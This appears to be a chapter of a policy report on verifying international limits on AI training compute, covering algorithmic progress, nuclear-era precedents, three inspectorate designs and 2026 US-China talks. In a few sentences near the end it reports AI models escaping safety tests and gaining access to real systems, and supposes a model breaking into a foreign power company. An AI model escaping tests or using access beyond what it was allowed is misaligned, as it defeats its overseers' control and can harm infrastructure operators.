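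The most serious objection to measuring chips is that developers keep learning to do more with fewer of them. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, though the true figure was probably somewhere between five and 14 months.

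At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only 10²⁴ about four and a half years from now. Estimates range from under three years to nearly eight. The data end in 2023, and AI has since begun to speed up AI research. If AI doubled the rate of progress, the central estimate would fall to just over two years.

Prices for using models have fallen much faster, but they don't directly measure the computing needed for training. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a given level of performance was falling by a factor of between nine and 900 a year, depending on the task. Sellers can cut prices because of cheaper chips, smaller models or more competition, and a small model may have learned from a large one that was expensive to train. A hundredfold fall in price therefore doesn't mean that a secret laboratory can train an equally capable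 model with a hundredth of the computing.

Some evidence also suggests that small projects benefit less from algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) argues that most of the measured gains came from changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. Spreading a run over computers in many places also still has serious drawbacks. By July 2026, the largest successful decentralised run had reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten.

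But a developer can add dangerous abilities to an existing model by fine-tuning it (training it further), which typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in the original training. A company can also train a large model in secret and use its answers to teach a smaller one that stays below the limit. Some abilities need no extra training, because a model can do better if it spends longer on each problem.

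Research is even harder to detect. An experiment of 10²² operations would take about four minutes on the 100,000 chips, or about 18 days on 16 chips. A researcher could test a promising idea at that scale without any inspector noticing, then email the result to a company with enough chips to use it.

Governments could respond by lowering the threshold as methods improve. If the computing needed for a dangerous model halves every eight months, the limit has to halve too. This works for a while, but each reduction subjects more universities and ordinary businesses to inspection, and inspectors have to account for a larger share of every data centre's time. Governments should write the reductions into the law at the start, because companies will oppose each new one.

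A second reply is to limit the research itself. Scher and colleagues would ban certain kinds of dangerous AI research as well as large training runs. Lifland (2026) proposes a milder first step in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Companies would regularly report how much computing they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, and outside auditors would check the reports. A government could then cap the share of computing used to make models more capable, for example at 10%.

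Research continues during a training delay like Anthropic's, so Lifland warns that progress could surge when training resumes, or that another country could steal the unused methods in the meantime. A cap on research computing would reduce both risks, because most new ideas need experiments. But auditors would have to decide which experiments count as capability research, and a company could call almost anything safety research. By Joy's rule, this makes the cap much harder to check than a count of chips.

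Another option is a delay before a company uses its newest model for research, like Anthropic's 14-day wait. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer the cap but would ideally have both, because the cap slows research immediately and the delay matters more later. Both policies require inspectors to know what the company's chips are doing.

The last reply is that even temporary limits provide time. Plan A assumes about ten years before someone can build a dangerous amount of computing that nobody can track. Ansari thinks the physical signs of a frontier training run could fade within a decade, and his figures suggest secure meters might take up to eight years to reach enough chips. That leaves very little time to benefit from the best devices, so governments should start with registers, visits and interviews and add better tools as they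 arrive. Even these first steps would make a secret frontier project much riskier. None of these measures would reliably stop a small group with a new idea and a few ordinary computers.

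## Who would run international inspections of AI?

No international body has the right to inspect an AI company. Researchers have designed several bodies that could carry out inspections, and the designs differ mainly in how much work they would let companies continue. The United States and China have the most advanced AI companies, so an inspectorate would achieve little without both countries. In 2026 the two governments agreed to discuss the risks and to warn each other about serious incidents, but they did not agree to admit each other's inspectors.

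### The plan to own dangerous nuclear work

Governments faced a similar problem after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In January 1946 the US State Department set up a committee on the international control of atomic energy under Dean Acheson, the department's second-ranking official. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led the committee's consultants. The others were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and executives from General Electric, Monsanto and New Jersey Bell Telephone.

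The consultants rejected the obvious solution of letting countries run their own nuclear plants and sending inspectors to check them. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what each owner intended. The consultants also doubted that good scientists would want to spend their careers as policemen, so the inspectors might know less than the people they were inspecting.

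The Acheson-Lilienthal report, published in March 1946, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries and companies could still do safer work under licence, such as making isotopes for medicine. An inspector who found an enrichment plant outside the authority's control wouldn't need to ask what it was for, because its existence would be a violation. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would have a clear warning and plants of their own.

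President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept most of it but added "condign punishment" for violators and barred permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing that punishment. Acheson and Lilienthal feared this would give Moscow an easy reason to refuse. Under his plan, the United States would dispose of its bombs only after the controls were working.

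The Soviet Union wanted disarmament to come before controls. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty under which countries would destroy all nuclear weapons within three months, with controls to be worked out separately. Soviet leaders also did not want a body with a Western majority running mines and plants on their territory. In December 1946 a UN commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan was never adopted, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

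Stalin was already building a bomb and would very likely have refused the original plan too, so Baruch's changes probably didn't decide the outcome. The disagreement about who should go first was more fundamental. The United States wouldn't give up its lead for a promise, and the Soviet Union wouldn't accept controls that left it behind until the last stage. An AI agreement would raise the same problem, with the countries in much the same roles.

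If governments applied the 1946 plan to Cedar, the invented AI company, an international authority would own its data centres and Cedar could rent time on them for harmless work. Buying the 100,000 chips in the earlier example would cost about $4 billion, at $40,000 each. Large governments could afford that, but they would also have to compensate Cedar's shareholders for a business that could no longer develop its main product.

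### An agency that checks the regulators

In 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It inspects nuclear plants that countries own, which is roughly the arrangement Lilienthal's consultants had advised against. Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes an AI version in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

Under this plan, Cedar would deal mostly with its own government. It would report planned frontier training runs, its security measures, its large data centres and the results of its safety tests. Later, it might need approval before starting a run. An International AI Agency would check whether national regulators were doing their jobs, and would also promote research and share AI's benefits. Belfield would build the agency in five phases:

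1. National AI safety institutes test frontier models.
2. The institutes strengthen their international network.
3. Governments develop common safeguards at AI summits.
4. The agency begins to monitor whether members follow the safeguards.
5. The agency tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

Trial inspections are a good idea because they let governments find problems before making binding promises. But there is little reason to leave them until last. A government could invite foreign inspectors to one willing data centre next year, without waiting for global safeguards. Belfield thinks international inspection institutions may take years or decades to build, as the nuclear ones did. That would be too slow if AI companies automate most of their research within a few years.

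The agency would get its power from a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement. Under it, a country without a certified system of regulation couldn't import advanced chips. Belfield points out that many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between six and 59 manufacturers. A cut-off would therefore be easier to enforce than many sanctions, and a Security Council veto couldn't block it.

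The threat works best on countries that have to buy American chips, which doesn't describe China very well. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the most advanced chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few of them while it tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". The United States could offer China better chips in return for inspections, but that offer will lose value as Chinese chips improve. Washington would also have to reverse its policy, since it tightened chip restrictions again in November.

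China is missing from the early phases too. Belfield expects the agency to grow out of cooperation between the United States and its allies, whose institutes formed the original network. He also proposes that these countries pool their frontier training in one large public-private project, and he leaves agreements with adversaries to the final phase. Such a project might be safer than several competing companies, but the Chinese government would probably see it as a bigger, better-funded rival and a reason to speed up its own AI development.

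### A coalition to stop superintelligence

Under the November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries with significant power over AI development. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks on compliance.

The draft's ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations is extremely strict. The limit is about a twentieth of the 2 × 10²⁵ operations that Belfield estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Companies would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, but not for smaller ones. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model requires.

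Cedar would have to report its chips and move them into monitored facilities. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips until engineers developed reliable devices to replace some visits. Cedar's researchers would have to give up work that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect, and inspectors could interview them about it. The company could still sell its existing models but would no longer develop frontier AI. This comes closer to Joy's relinquishment than anything in the IAEA model.

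Each of the two powers would keep gathering its own intelligence on the other, and the agreement would protect its right to do so. Neither would have to trust an international official. This arrangement is realistic because neither government would rely on somebody else's report about a project it thought could destroy it.

Enforcement would work much better against small countries than against the United States and China, the two leaders. If a small country built a secret data centre, the two could impose sanctions and visa bans, cut off its supply of chips, and if necessary disrupt the project. If the United States or China cheated, the council could hardly punish it, and the other country's main response would be to resume its own work. Baruch wanted to solve this problem by removing the veto, but changing a voting rule doesn't give anyone the power to compel a nuclear-armed state.

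The agreement would therefore depend on catching a violation quickly. Suppose one side secretly starts the 90-day run described earlier, inspectors notice after a week, and the other side takes another week to restart. The violator would then have a two-week lead. If a hidden site runs for a year before anyone finds it, the advantage could be decisive.

### A copy of the chemical weapons treaty

A third design would copy the CWC. Members would agree on limits, pass laws that bind their companies, and declare their chips, data centres and large training runs. International inspectors would visit a sample of declared sites under managed access rules. Any member could also request a challenge inspection of an undeclared site.

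A challenge inspection suits a large data centre better than a small laboratory. A host that delayed inspectors for four days could delete every file, but it couldn't remove 100,000 chips while the inspectors watched the exits. The inspectors might never learn what the chips had been used for, but they wouldn't need to if the treaty also banned large undeclared collections of chips, as Scher and colleagues propose. They could then prove a violation by counting the chips, an advantage that Lilienthal's consultants wanted for inspections of uranium plants.

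The more serious weakness is political. Requesting a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention implies an accusation, and no government has ever been willing to do it. An AI treaty could avoid this by giving each side a yearly quota of short-notice visits, which would make inspections routine. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty did this for declared sites, with 20 inspections a year at first. For AI, the quota should also cover some undeclared buildings.

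The table compares the three designs.

| | International AI Agency | Superintelligence agreement | Copy of the CWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | American allies first, then others | The United States and China first, then as many countries as possible | Any country |
| **What it limits** | Unsafe, insecure or secret frontier training | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | Whatever training or chip use members agree to limit |
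| **Who inspects** | National regulators, with the agency checking them | Coalition inspectors, backed by American and Chinese intelligence | An international inspectorate |
| **What companies declare** | Planned frontier runs, security, large data centres and test results | Chips, and training runs that need approval | Chips, sites and large runs, through their governments |
| **Disputes** | The agency decides whether to certify a country's regulation | The Executive Council governs the agreement | Members consult, go to an executive council, or request a challenge inspection |
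| **Violations** | Loss of access to advanced chips | Sanctions, visa bans, or disruption of the project | Loss of treaty rights, joint sanctions, or referral to the United Nations |
| **Leaving** | The country loses its certified access to chips | The country faces the same pressure as any outsider | 90 days' notice, if the country says its supreme interests are at risk |

The exit rule needs more attention than it usually gets. A country that left the CWC would still have to build a weapons plant, but one that left an AI treaty might already have a data centre full of chips. Ninety days' notice is only as long as the example training run, so Finke's proposed four months is a little safer. Either notice period helps only if inspectors can stay until the last day and confirm that the run hasn't started early.

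### What the United States and China have agreed

The official talks came out of a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. The paper predicted that the two sides would worry about verification and about each other's intentions, access and relative advantage.

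Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Washington in September and agreed to hold the next round by November and on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. The White House said the two governments had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese version quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it AI throughout.

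By mid-November, the public still didn't know who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. The hacking incidents of 2026 make this plausible. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would need to know within hours that nobody had ordered the break-in.

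Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, he announced that they had agreed on human involvement in any major military action that uses AI. The agreement goes further than the one Xi and President Biden made in 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it would be extremely hard to verify, because an inspector would need access to each country's military command systems, and a human who approves whatever the computer recommends would satisfy the wording.

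These steps still have some value. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends limited exchanges about new threats and about ways to test for dangerous abilities, where it thinks American researchers have the most experience to share. Joint work on tests would give the two countries a common definition of a dangerous model, which inspectors need before they can enforce a limit.

### Who else wants an inspectorate?

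On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for tighter control of frontier AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, lists Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Norway and Singapore among the countries. They want mandatory tests before a model's release, involving outside experts who have enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents.

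Their most ambitious request is that UN members consider creating an international body to set standards, verify compliance and bring countries together when AI crosses agreed thresholds. The wording doesn't commit anyone to creating it. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, so most of the companies such a body would need to inspect are outside the signatories' control. Britain may still help, because its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's G20 presidency.

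Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Just Security), argue that technology executives' warnings call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. A post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog argues for a dedicated institution, with the IAEA as the precedent. It starts from China's July 2025 proposal for a global AI organisation, which China suggested basing in Shanghai. A forum for cooperation would be much easier to create than an inspectorate, and China's support for a forum doesn't mean it would accept inspections.

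Researchers from the two countries have gone further than their governments. On 24 November 2026 the nonprofit Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by a team that included Chinese and American scholars. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) ask how to turn a goal into a "concrete, checkable" claim. For example, the goal "we will develop AI responsibly" could become the claim "we will train no model with more than 10²⁶ operations". They discuss verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, which seem to match the human inspectors, mathematical proofs and monitored hardware described earlier.

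The team doesn't claim these methods are ready, and says officials and industry will have to help find arrangements both countries can accept. It also wants the countries to develop verification tools in a way both can trust. That is probably the paper's most useful suggestion, because neither country would trust a device the other had built alone.

### Would Washington or Beijing accept inspectors?

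Trump's stated position makes an early treaty unlikely. In September he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent argues that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks is for American laboratories to stay ahead. Scher and colleagues admit that an agreement that stopped frontier training would end the American lead.

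Xi has been more willing to talk about limits. At the White House he urged that AI remain "under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre, thinks the two countries are beginning to agree on the importance of AI safety, and cites recent statements by the heads of leading laboratories in both. This is encouraging, but a country that is behind has an interest in slowing the leader. China's willingness to let foreigners count the chips in its own data centres would be a better test of its position.

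China would have some reason to refuse. American officials have spent years trying to limit its access to chips, and a full register would show them where the restrictions were working. Washington would worry more about its companies' secrets. Scher and colleagues accept the risk of leaks to avoid a worse outcome.

One way to reduce the danger is to choose inspectors who can't use what they learn. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that a country with its own frontier laboratories might go easy on them or spy on their rivals. Australia has none, so the Australian think tank wants the country to develop verification methods and test them in working data centres. The paper concedes that China wouldn't regard a close American ally as neutral. A mixed team, perhaps with Australians, Singaporeans and Brazilians, would be more acceptable, though any of them could still pass secrets to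 a larger power.

The Lowy Institute cites the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests as a precedent. When one country could block the negotiations by withholding consensus, Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly. Australia now hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities. The treaty still isn't in force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it, but its monitoring network already operates and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Governments could likewise pay for an AI inspectorate's instruments, staff and trial visits before they agree on the treaty it would enforce.

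### Could the inspectorate itself become dangerous?

A body that could decide who may use large amounts of computing would have enormous power. Under the superintelligence agreement, two governments would hold much of that power. They could forbid research in other countries while keeping the most chips and the best existing models. An authoritarian government could also use the search for forbidden research as an excuse to watch its scientists.

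Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates some risk of this kind. They argue that the risk is smaller than on the present course, where the winner of the race might use AI for surveillance and repression on a scale nobody could resist. They also think a small council could change the rules quickly as the technology changed. Both points are reasonable, but such a council could also abuse its power quickly. The agreement would be safer if its restrictions lapsed every few years unless a wider group of members renewed them.

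Countries outside the council would want something in return for obeying it. Scher and colleagues suggest offering them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The 21 governments insist that control of AI must not widen the gap between countries that benefit from the technology and those that don't. The IAEA made a similar bargain when it promised to help its members with peaceful nuclear technology.

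Inspections could also protect the companies that are already ahead. Suppose Cedar trained its best model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations before a treaty limited everyone to 10²⁴. A new company would have to compete with a three-hundredth of the computing, and Cedar might profit easily for years. Belfield's higher threshold avoids much of this problem, since he wants to regulate only the five to ten largest developers. A stricter treaty would need another remedy, such as making Cedar license its old model to competitors at a regulated price.

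Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of around a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction, and argue that governments already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. Someone who agrees with that estimate should accept an intrusive and somewhat unfair inspectorate, but a person who thinks the chance is one in a million would reasonably refuse, and would find Belfield's gradual agency much easier to defend.

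### What might change governments' minds?

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist, and offer a staged version that could start with smaller steps. They expect more countries to join as leaders come to understand the risks. They also point out that a government might want a halt for reasons other than fear of extinction, such as automation destroying jobs too quickly, terrorists using AI to design weapons, or a rival's AI threatening its nuclear deterrent.

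Frightening events have led to stronger arms control before. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests two months later. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was checking its declared sites. Governments responded in 1997 with a stronger model agreement that lets the agency search more widely for undeclared nuclear work.

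The AI incidents of 2026 have had a smaller effect of the same kind. The 21 governments justified their appeal partly by citing models that had escaped safety tests and gained access to real systems. A worse incident could produce a treaty, but it could also make each country suspect the other and race harder. Governments are more likely to choose the treaty if they already have a draft, a tested inspection method and officials who know their counterparts.

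Waiting for such an event is also risky. Scher and colleagues warn that chips will spread, more companies will learn to make them, and AI may begin to improve itself rapidly, all of which would make inspections harder. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, similarly says that time is in shortest supply. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could usefully agree on what counts as a reportable incident, and then let a few technicians from each country try to count the chips at one ordinary data centre in the other.
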